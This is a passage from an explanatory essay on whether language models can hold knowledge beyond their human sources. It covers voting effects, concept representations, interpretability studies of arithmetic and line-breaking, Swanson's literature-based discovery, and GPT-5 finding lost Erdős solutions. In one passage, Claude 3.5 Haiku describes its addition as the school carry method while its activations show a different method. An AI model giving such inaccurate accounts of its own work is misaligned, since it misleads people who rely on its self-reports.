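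They also proved that, in their setting, a model can't transcend its sources at temperature 1. The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question. A perfectly trained model then reproduces the average of the experts' behaviour, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's. The model transcends the experts at a low enough temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would beat the best expert.

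Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its training games. In common positions, the moves in the games capped at 1,500 varied less than those in the other two sets, so a vote among them could correct less. This is plausible, but the first two models reached about the same level despite different training data, so the small network may have been unable to play much better than that.

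### When a vote helps

Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average 60.6 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

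This result depends on the judges answering independently. Suppose they all learned from the same faulty textbook and so get the same 30 per cent of questions wrong. To be right 60 per cent of the time overall, each must be right on about 86 per cent of the remaining questions. The majority will then be right on nearly all of the remaining questions, but still wrong on the 30 per cent that every judge gets wrong.

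| How the judges err | Each judge is right | The majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 98% |
| All wrong together on 30% of questions, independently on the rest | 60% | 70% |
| Always all right or all wrong together | 60% | 60% |
| Independently, but most people are misled | 40% | 2% |

If many of the people who wrote a model's training text share a false belief, the model will repeat it more consistently at a low temperature, which turns a common misconception into a near-certain error.

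Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguished voting among sources from two other ways a model can outdo them. They took the structure of a database of real facts, gave everything in it an invented name so that no model could already know the answers, and had simulated experts write sentences about it. In the first experiment, each expert got as few as 20 per cent of the facts right, and the errors were random. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0. Only about 20 experts gave the correct answer to a question, but the other 80 were split among many wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model did little better than a single expert.

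The vote fails when people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90 per cent of legal questions and 50 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. Each averages 70 per cent over both fields. If each wrote half of the text in each field, a model that reproduced the mixture would also score 70 per cent. If the lawyer wrote 80 per cent of the legal text and the doctor 80 per cent of the medical text, the model would score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82 per cent. It would beat both of them even at temperature 1, because most of the text in each field would come from the expert in it. In Abreu and colleagues' version, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, but the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects.

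The third way is to combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could. The model answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 per cent correctly.

### Does removing noise give new concepts?

In a vote, the winning answer is always one that somebody gave. The chess model may play better than anyone in its training data, but its choices are mostly what weak players do when they aren't blundering. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The other two mechanisms don't supply new concepts either, since choosing the right expert gives the model specialist knowledge and combining facts gives it collective knowledge. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out what they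 call "skill discovery", the case that would matter most for M − H.

In the chess experiment, however, most positions after about 15 moves have never occurred in any recorded game, so the model can't choose a move by majority vote. It needs an internal representation that captures which earlier positions resemble the new one in ways that matter. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the activations of the model's last layer, positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together. This representation could in principle contain concepts that the weak players lacked. The researchers did not test this by looking in the 1,000-rated model for concepts that only stronger players have. Any such concept would be new only relative to the players in the training data, since a rating of 1,500 is well within human reach.

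Averaging measurements can reveal more than counting votes. If thousands of clerks record the water level, each may be wrong by several centimetres, yet the average of their readings can show a slow rise that none of them noticed. A model that predicts such records well may have to represent that rise, which would be a new fact and perhaps the beginning of a new concept. The chess results, however, are evidence only of human play with fewer mistakes.

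### Does the model learn the world or people's picture of it?

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, argue that language models learn the human model of the world rather than the world itself. People take in around a billion bits per second through their senses, by one estimate the paper cites, but human behaviour carries only about 10. What people think and write about is therefore a compressed version of their surroundings, built from abstractions such as numbers. It leaves out whatever escapes both their senses and their instruments. A model trained on text learns this compressed version, which would explain why it does so well on tasks that suit human ideas.

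Information theory supports part of this view. If facts about the world reach the text only through writers' minds, the text can't contain more information about the world than those minds did. A model trained only on text can't learn about something that left no trace in it. But people can pass on information without having the concept needed to make sense of it, as the clerk does with the tides. And some of what developers collect as text, such as sensor logs and genome sequences, has hardly passed through anyone's mind.

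Liu and colleagues' main theorem might seem to settle the matter, because it concerns how next-token prediction recovers human-interpretable concepts. They assume that a set of hidden variables c, the concepts, produces both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

The sum runs over every combination of values that the concepts can take. They also assume that the network has learned the true probability of each next token. Like most language models, it computes this by taking the dot product of its last-layer activation, f(x), with a vector for each token. Setting the two descriptions equal gives

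f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts given the context, and A and b are fixed. For a single yes-or-no concept, such as whether the tide is going out, the activation moves along one direction in proportion to the concept's log-odds, which are 0 at a probability of 50 per cent, 2.2 at 90 per cent and 4.6 at 99 per cent. The theorem helps explain why researchers so often find concepts represented as directions.

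The approximation holds only if the token vectors are varied enough, the text almost determines which concepts produced it, and changing a single token shifts the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. The result covers only the last layer, although researchers often find concepts in earlier ones. Liu and colleagues tested the theorem's predictions on 27 pairs of opposites, such as male and female or singular and plural, in several families of models. The direction that separated each pair largely matched the one a trained classifier used, as predicted.

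Their check on whether the text determines the concepts was less encouraging. The theorem needs the remaining uncertainty about the concepts to be close to 0, but on their rough measure it was below about 0.75 in only 5 per cent of cases. The measure probably exaggerates the problem, because it makes 27 concepts share a total probability of 1 even though several may be present at once. Even so, the result gives little support to the assumption.

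More importantly, the theorem does not show that the concepts are human ones. Liu and colleagues describe the hidden variables as human-interpretable when they set up the problem, but the proof never uses this property. The same algebra would work if c stood for the position of the moon or an undiagnosed disease, provided that it influenced the text in the required way. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes human interpretability part of the definition of a concept, which rules out concepts beyond human grasp, whatever the network contains. The experiments can't show that the concepts are all human ones either, because they tested only for distinctions that people had already labelled. If anything, the theorem helps Yudkowsky's side, since it describes a predictor that recovers the causes of its text, whatever they are.

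It doesn't prove that side either, because it starts from a network that already predicts perfectly. A real network has limited capacity and data, and may achieve most of its possible reduction in loss by learning familiar patterns. The 2026 paper also explains why a new concept would be hard to extract even from an ideal network. Many different sets of concepts can produce the same activations, especially when there are more concepts than numbers in the layer. Requiring only a few concepts to be active at a time narrows the choice, but several solutions may remain, and some may be noise. An unfamiliar direction found this way could easily be an artefact of the method.

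So a model trained on human text can know more than the people who wrote it, but it won't necessarily. Text also seems to be an inefficient source of some kinds of knowledge. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), predicting general text may give a model implicit knowledge of the world, but further training on records of actions and their results makes it better at predicting what an action will do. The best places to look for unknown concepts are probably large bodies of data that people don't understand, such as weather measurements or protein sequences, rather than essays, whose writers have usually interpreted the material already.

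## Do models do familiar tasks by methods no human devised?

Human text contains many sums with their answers, but far fewer with the steps written out. When a model learns to predict the "95" after "36 + 59 =", training rewards the right token whatever method the model uses to produce it. Simple tasks like this are therefore a good place to look for methods that people did not supply, and researchers can check every answer.

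### Addition as rotation

The clearest case is a tiny network that learned only one kind of sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) to add modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the unseen pairs right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

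A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and 2π is a full turn. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

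sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Suppose the modulus is 5 and k is 1, so that each step is 72 degrees. To add 3 and 4, the network starts from 216 and 288 degrees. The cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and the sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which belong to an angle of 144 degrees, or two steps. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)):

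| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to 2, which is correct because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. With a modulus of 113, a single value of k would be unreliable, since some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five values of k. Different wrong answers score nearly as high as the right one for each value, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

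Nanda and colleagues found the method after noticing that the network's weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to identify five key frequencies. Removing any one of these from the output made the loss much worse. Removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. When the researchers blocked the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the key frequencies, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The rotation method therefore explains nearly everything this network does.

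*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings can learn different circuits for modular addition. It proposes one abstract algorithm to cover them.

### Numbers on a helix

A network trained only on remainders has little in common with one trained on general text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for rotation in three language models with six to eight billion weights. They gave one of them, GPT-J, the numbers from 0 to 360, applied a Fourier transform to its activations, and found that they repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Along another direction, the activations increased steadily with the size of the number. Together with a period of 100, these patterns form a kind of helix that gives each number a position on four circles and along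 a line.

If a model adds the angles on each circle, 36 + 59 works out like this:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is about 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the activations were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the shorter periods help determine the last digit.

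To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the point on the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score 86 per cent as much as inserting the model's own activation for the right number did. They also wrote formulas, based on the helix, for the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons. The neurons kept roughly 75 per cent of their usual performance when the formulas replaced their real inputs.

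Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines the two angles. They showed that helices for the two numbers go in and a helix for the sum comes out, and inferred the trigonometry in between. The helix also worked less well for multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers with more than a helix.

The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit the decimal notation in the training text, but the small network's frequencies have no such connection with human habits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models all develop periodic representations of numbers. How easily a simple classifier can use these representations depends on the data, the architecture, how the text is split into tokens and the training algorithm.

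### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. This network has 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can describe. The researchers then traced which features led to the answer.

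The model computes the rough size and the last digit of the sum in parallel. One path goes from "about 36 plus about 60" to "near 92". The other goes from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough estimate only has to be within about 5 of the right answer.

Anthropic's researchers checked this by suppressing features in the model. Without the features for "ends in 6", it confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit. The 8 could come from adding the remaining 9 to itself. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give a number ending in 2, so this doesn't fully explain the errors.

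The model also uses the "6 plus 9" feature outside arithmetic problems, as one would expect of a concept. In one text, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so the answer is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model predicted that a measurement starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45.

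When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But its activations as it produced the answer showed the same two paths as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learns its method of calculation separately during training. Anthropic compares this to people, who don't know all the details of how their own brains work either. Asking a model how it does something is therefore a poor way to discover an unfamiliar method, because the model will most likely describe a familiar one.

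Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### One algorithm or many small rules?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) doubt that language models use any single procedure for arithmetic. They studied four models, including GPT-J. To find which components matter, they replaced each one's activations in turn with those from a different arithmetic problem. In Llama3-8B, the selected components accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on the four basic operations. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough.

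Most of these neurons seem to follow narrow rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, while another may respond because the first number is even. Each rule contributes a little support, and the right answer, 158, ends up with the most. A program matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The sums the models got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the mistakes, but these neurons gave the right answer less support.

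Many small rules and rotation on a helix can both describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, and it also detects one position on the circle with period 10. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for a different period. This supports a combined account in which neurons that individually look like rules together represent a position on the circle. That account may not cover everything. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Baeumel and colleagues in which models used a method closer to the one people learn at school, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even where a three-digit number was a single token.

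Feucht and colleagues were studying a different question, how the model works out which month comes six months after August. The model takes August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Rotation by six steps had seemed a natural method, because language models arrange the months in a circle and because of the earlier results on modular addition. When the researchers moved the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they moved the result of the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to give 14 or 114. Across all the month questions, this second experiment gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases.

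The model often found the right sum even when it named the wrong month, so some of its errors came from converting the sum to a month. Many people would count months the same way. The researchers did find a circle, but they would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model rotates.

### Deciding where to break a line

Much of the text that models learn from, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to compute how many more characters fit on it. People can see the remaining space, but a model receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

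In one example, the line width is 50 and the current line has 42 characters. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" needs nine characters with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions, and the line width as a position on a similar curve. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates one curve against the other so that a count of 45, say, points in the same direction as a width of 50. Their dot product is therefore large when the line is nearly full. A single head can't distinguish five remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances.

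The model also represents the length of the likely next word, in directions almost perpendicular to those for the remaining space. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they removed the six dimensions for the character count, which seriously impaired the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Second, they replaced the count in the activation with another, which changed whether the model broke the line. Third, they used the mechanism to design an illusion. In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting, and some of the counting heads respond to it. When the researchers put "@@" into the sentence about aluminum, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings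 they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were also related to code.

The flat boundary alone separates line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a random line break above a random other token 91 per cent of the time. Some errors come from wrong guesses about the next word. The study does not explain how the model estimates the width from earlier lines of unequal length, or how it deals with words made of several tokens.

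### New algorithms or new concepts?

These methods do well on most of the five tests for a concept unknown to humans. Researchers found the relevant quantities in the activations and showed that changing them had specific effects. In most cases, they also showed that removing them made the answers worse. The risk of an artefact is greatest for the narrow rules, because Nikankin and colleagues wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons and accepted a match if the expected and actual responses overlapped by more than 60 per cent. The experiments with switched-off neurons make it unlikely that the rules are imaginary, but a different list might have worked equally well.

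The remaining test is whether any human had the idea already, and each method has a fairly close human precedent.

| Task | What the network does | Human precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Adding modulo 113 | Adds angles at five frequencies | Moving a clock's hand forward |
| Adding 36 and 59 | Finds the rough size and last digit in parallel | Estimating a bill, then checking the pennies |
| Counting months | Adds ordinary numbers, then converts | Treating August as month 8 |
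| Breaking a line | Rotates a curve of counts against a curve of widths | A typewriter bell that rings shortly before the margin |

The mathematics is old too. The identities for adding angles are many centuries old, and astronomers in the late sixteenth century used a related identity to multiply long numbers with tables of cosines. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the work on modular addition to other operations, such as combining permutations. It uses representation theory, a branch of mathematics that dates from the 1890s.

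The small network's method is probably a new algorithm. There is no sign that anyone had ever found a remainder by adding up five cosine waves, and nobody had a reason to, because subtracting 113 is much easier for a person. But the method isn't a new concept, because a person can follow a short description of it in terms of angles and remainders and work through an example by hand.

The two-path addition and the months are weaker evidence of novelty, since people can and do calculate in similar ways. Whether the line-breaking method is new depends on the level of detail. A word processor also counts characters, subtracts and compares, but not by rotating curves in six dimensions. The features for the count resemble place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that respond when the animal is at a particular location, so brains may use similar codes that no one designed.

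A procedure is arguably a piece of knowledge in itself. A child who learns long division gains something, even if they could already subtract and multiply. It is therefore reasonable to count a new algorithm that helps a model solve a task as machine-only knowledge until researchers find it. But the algorithm is not a new concept, because, like long division, it is a short combination of things already known. Learning it would require a new concept if some intermediate quantity in the procedure had no short description, but in the cases so far, these quantities are things like a last digit or the number of characters left. These methods also offer people little, unlike the faster algorithms that AI systems output as results.

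### Would researchers recognise an unfamiliar algorithm?

Perhaps these explanations look familiar because researchers can only recognise algorithms they already know. Nikankin and colleagues admit that they imposed human categories on the neurons, and they could not clearly identify the patterns of the 9 per cent that matched no rule. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line-breaking by testing for quantities they expected to find, but made little progress because the model represented different ones. They succeeded after they extracted features without deciding beforehand what the features should represent. Even then, they struggled to tell the features apart until they tested them on specially made texts, and their geometric analysis worked because they could measure the quantities involved, such as character counts.

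*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that small networks trained to multiply modulo a prime learned to do it by adding discrete logarithms, much as a slide rule multiplies by adding ordinary logarithms. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 from 2⁰ to 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers repeat every four, so 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, which is 2, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Under the usual Fourier transform, which is suited to addition, the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a method harder to understand than the one for addition. Under a version suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remained.

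This result supports the worry, because an orderly method looked like a mess until someone tried the right mathematics, and it might still look like one if that mathematics had not existed. But the explanation was an old idea, which is a reason not to treat everything researchers cannot explain as a sign of alien knowledge.

The more behaviour a known method leaves unexplained, the more room there is for an unknown one. In the network that adds modulo 113, there is hardly any room, since discarding everything outside the five frequencies improves its predictions. In GPT-J, the formulas fall about a quarter short of the real neurons' performance, and for roughly three in four prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, tracing gives no satisfying account. These gaps could contain unfamiliar algorithms, familiar ones that the tools miss, or noise.

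## Can a model hold knowledge that humanity has but no person has?

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome without doing any medical research of his own. People with Raynaud's lose circulation in their fingers in the cold. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson compared the titles of articles on Raynaud's with those of articles on fish oil. Patients with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood and platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clump together easily, and fish oil contains a fatty acid, EPA, that reduces both. Swanson wrote in a 1989 letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, that nobody had previously suggested giving fish oil to these patients.

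Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge". Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, explains that the knowledge is published but split between fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. Swanson's method looks for a shared middle term, B:

fish oil (A) reduces blood thickness (B)

blood thickness (B) is high in Raynaud's (C)

so fish oil (A) might help with Raynaud's (C)

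The conclusion is only a hypothesis, because the effect on the blood could be too small to matter, or thick blood could be a result of the disease. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, five of the 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients with an underlying disease did not benefit.

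Swanson took the trial as support for his method, but it was small. If fish oil did nothing, at least five of those six patients would still be in the fish-oil group by chance about one time in eight. The doctors also gave their own reason for expecting a benefit, the effect of these fatty acids on blood vessels, so they may have had the idea independently. Even in this famous case, it is hard to be sure that no one person had put the two halves together.

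Swanson found other pairs the same way, including magnesium and migraine. Later researchers automated parts of the method, but two literatures often share a term just because both are about medicine, so Swanson's program ignored several thousand common words. An expert still had to review the results. Bekhuis notes that developers usually tested new systems by checking whether they could repeat Swanson's discoveries, because there was no other agreed test. A system can pass that test by being tuned to a few known answers.

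In 2019, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues trained a small network on about 3.3 million abstracts to give each word a vector, so that words used in similar contexts had similar vectors (*Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*). They ranked materials by how close their vectors were to the one for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A material could rank highly without ever having appeared beside that word, if it appeared beside the same other words as known thermoelectrics. When the researchers used only abstracts from before a given year, the top 50 unstudied candidates were on average eight times as likely as random unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics in the next five years. This partly measures which materials researchers considered worth trying, rather than which ones work.

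### Facts scattered through training

A language model can combine two facts when someone asks a question, by recalling or looking up both and writing out the conclusion. It can also combine them during training, so that the conclusion is stored in its weights. The model holds the knowledge before anyone asks only in the second case.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested the second case. They further trained GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on distances from known cities to places with names such as "City 50337". City 50337 is about 16,900 km from Sydney, for example, which places it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third usually leaves one. Together, the distances imply that City 50337 is Paris, but no training document identifies it.

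There were five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not copy the location of a near neighbour. After training, they asked what City 50337 was, without showing any of the distances or letting the model write out its reasoning. The model named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five. It could also use the answer to choose a typical food of the place from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right one a probability of 57 per cent.

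Four other tasks tested the same ability on different material:

| Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single coin flips | How biased the coin is | Its probabilities distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% one in 22 of 24 trained models |
| Inputs and outputs of a named function | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions, poor for more complex ones |
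| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd | The hidden values | 80% probability on the right values |
| Inputs and outputs of two functions with no names | Which two functions they are | Better than guessing, but poor |

The coin task comes closest to a pattern that no reader would notice. Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, but each training example contained very few.

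Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the examples directly into the prompt, again without allowing written reasoning. GPT-3.5 did worse this way in every task, and going from ten examples to 200 hardly helped. It therefore probably worked out the hidden facts during training rather than by recalling the examples when asked. One plausible explanation is that the model already had a representation of Paris from which it could estimate distances. Connecting the new name to that representation would improve thousands of predictions at once, while memorising the distances would take many separate changes. The researchers could not check this because they had no access to the models' weights.

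GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. But Treutlein and colleagues thought the ability was too unreliable in 2024 models to matter much in realistic settings, where relevant documents are mixed with a huge number of irrelevant ones. Both models are now long out of date. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behaviour they are given later. It also cites experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training data had shown to be reliable. That would help a model combine findings from a literature full of contradictory claims.

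### Predicting the results of experiments

Real scientific literature is a harder test, because the hints are noisy and nobody has planted the answer. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, they wrote a second version with a different result, such as an increase in place of a decrease. Each model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. The researchers gave the same choice to 171 neuroscientists.

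The models averaged 81.4 per cent and the neuroscientists 63.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Counting only answers from those who rated themselves most expert on each question raised the human score to 66.2 per cent. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, and base models did better than the versions trained for conversation.

To check for memorisation, Luo and colleagues looked for texts that ordinary compression software compresses poorly but the model predicts well. The Gettysburg Address fit this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, the measure detects only heavy memorisation. For models with known training data, it gave similar values for articles in that data and articles outside it. Other evidence also suggests that memorisation does not explain the results. The researchers knew that BrainBench was absent from some models'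 training data. The models also did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have been in the training data as preprints, than on later ones.

Another kind of leak is harder to exclude. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so the way they introduce the problem may hint at what they found. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were using the rest of the abstract, but they could have been using either its methods or its hints. The neuroscientists had the same hints and made less use of them. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also do very well on BrainBench, so the models' success doesn't have to involve anything like a scientist's reasoning.

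The difficulty of a question for models correlated only weakly with its difficulty for people (0.15), but strongly from one model to another (0.75). If the models had the same knowledge as the experts and only used it more reliably, one would expect a higher correlation between models and people. The models were therefore probably drawing on regularities spread across many papers, which no neuroscientist had read in full.

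Later tests are less favourable to the models. *SciPredict* (2026) set 405 tasks based on recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models were right on 14 to 26 per cent, depending on the model, and human experts on about 20 per cent. Unlike the models, the experts could tell when their predictions were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered predictable. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. Success may depend on the field, since *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which models could predict the results of social science experiments.

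Background knowledge from text also helps models with new numerical data. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) gave five language models 100 examples from each of six datasets released after their training. The models accounted for 76 to 90 per cent of the variation in the results, about the same as the best standard statistical methods (83 to 85 per cent). As the title suggests, column names give a language model information that standard methods lack. But much of this information must be common knowledge, such as the effect of rain on cycling.

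### Lost solutions to Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and Weil deleted the post. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, his colleague Sébastien Bubeck had correctly described one of these finds as a literature search before Weil's post. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet.

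GPT-5 found published solutions to Erdős problems that were hard to find. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems counted a problem as "open" if at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a solution and failed. The answer to problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Even a published review of the 1961 paper had missed it. Another solution followed from a more general theorem in a paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem.

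In one case GPT-5 had to add a step. Part of Problem 750 is to find a certain kind of network in which any group of m points contains nearly m/2 points with no links between them. A 1982 paper had proved a slightly different result, that nearly all the points in any such group can be split into two sides with links only between the sides. If 90 points in a group of 100 can be split this way, the larger side has at least 45 points, and none of them are linked to one another. The step is easy, but it is the kind Swanson had in mind, because the published theorem did not state the answer to Erdős's question.

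The other cases involve lost knowledge. Somebody had known each answer and written it down, so humanity already had the answers, even if no living mathematician remembered them.

People can also mistake overlooked knowledge for a discovery. Bubeck and colleagues include an account by two computer scientists who asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false arguments, it produced an elegant proof. The two researchers later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without identifying the source, although it found Alon's paper when they asked again in a new conversation.

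Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a similar disappointment on Christmas 2025, when two enthusiasts announced an AI solution to problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini model, run on 700 problems marked as open, had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* warns that it is often unclear how much of an announced solution was already in the literature, and so in the training data.

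The same ability makes it easier to test whether an idea is new. Mathematicians now post failed AI searches on Bloom's site as evidence that a solution has probably not been published. These searches cover far more of the written record than any person could, though they don't reveal what experts know but have never written down.

### Why did models that had read so much discover so little?

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised almost every known fact "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". A person who knew that much would presumably notice connections like Swanson's all the time.

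In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern suggests that language models lack two things. Their weights are frozen after training, so they can't learn from their own work. They also think only when prompted, while a human brain keeps working in the background and sometimes produces an idea about a subject the person hasn't considered for years. Gwern proposes a loop to imitate this. A program picks two facts at random from a store, one model looks for a connection between them, and another judges whether the result is interesting. Good results are added to the store, where they can be combined with other facts.

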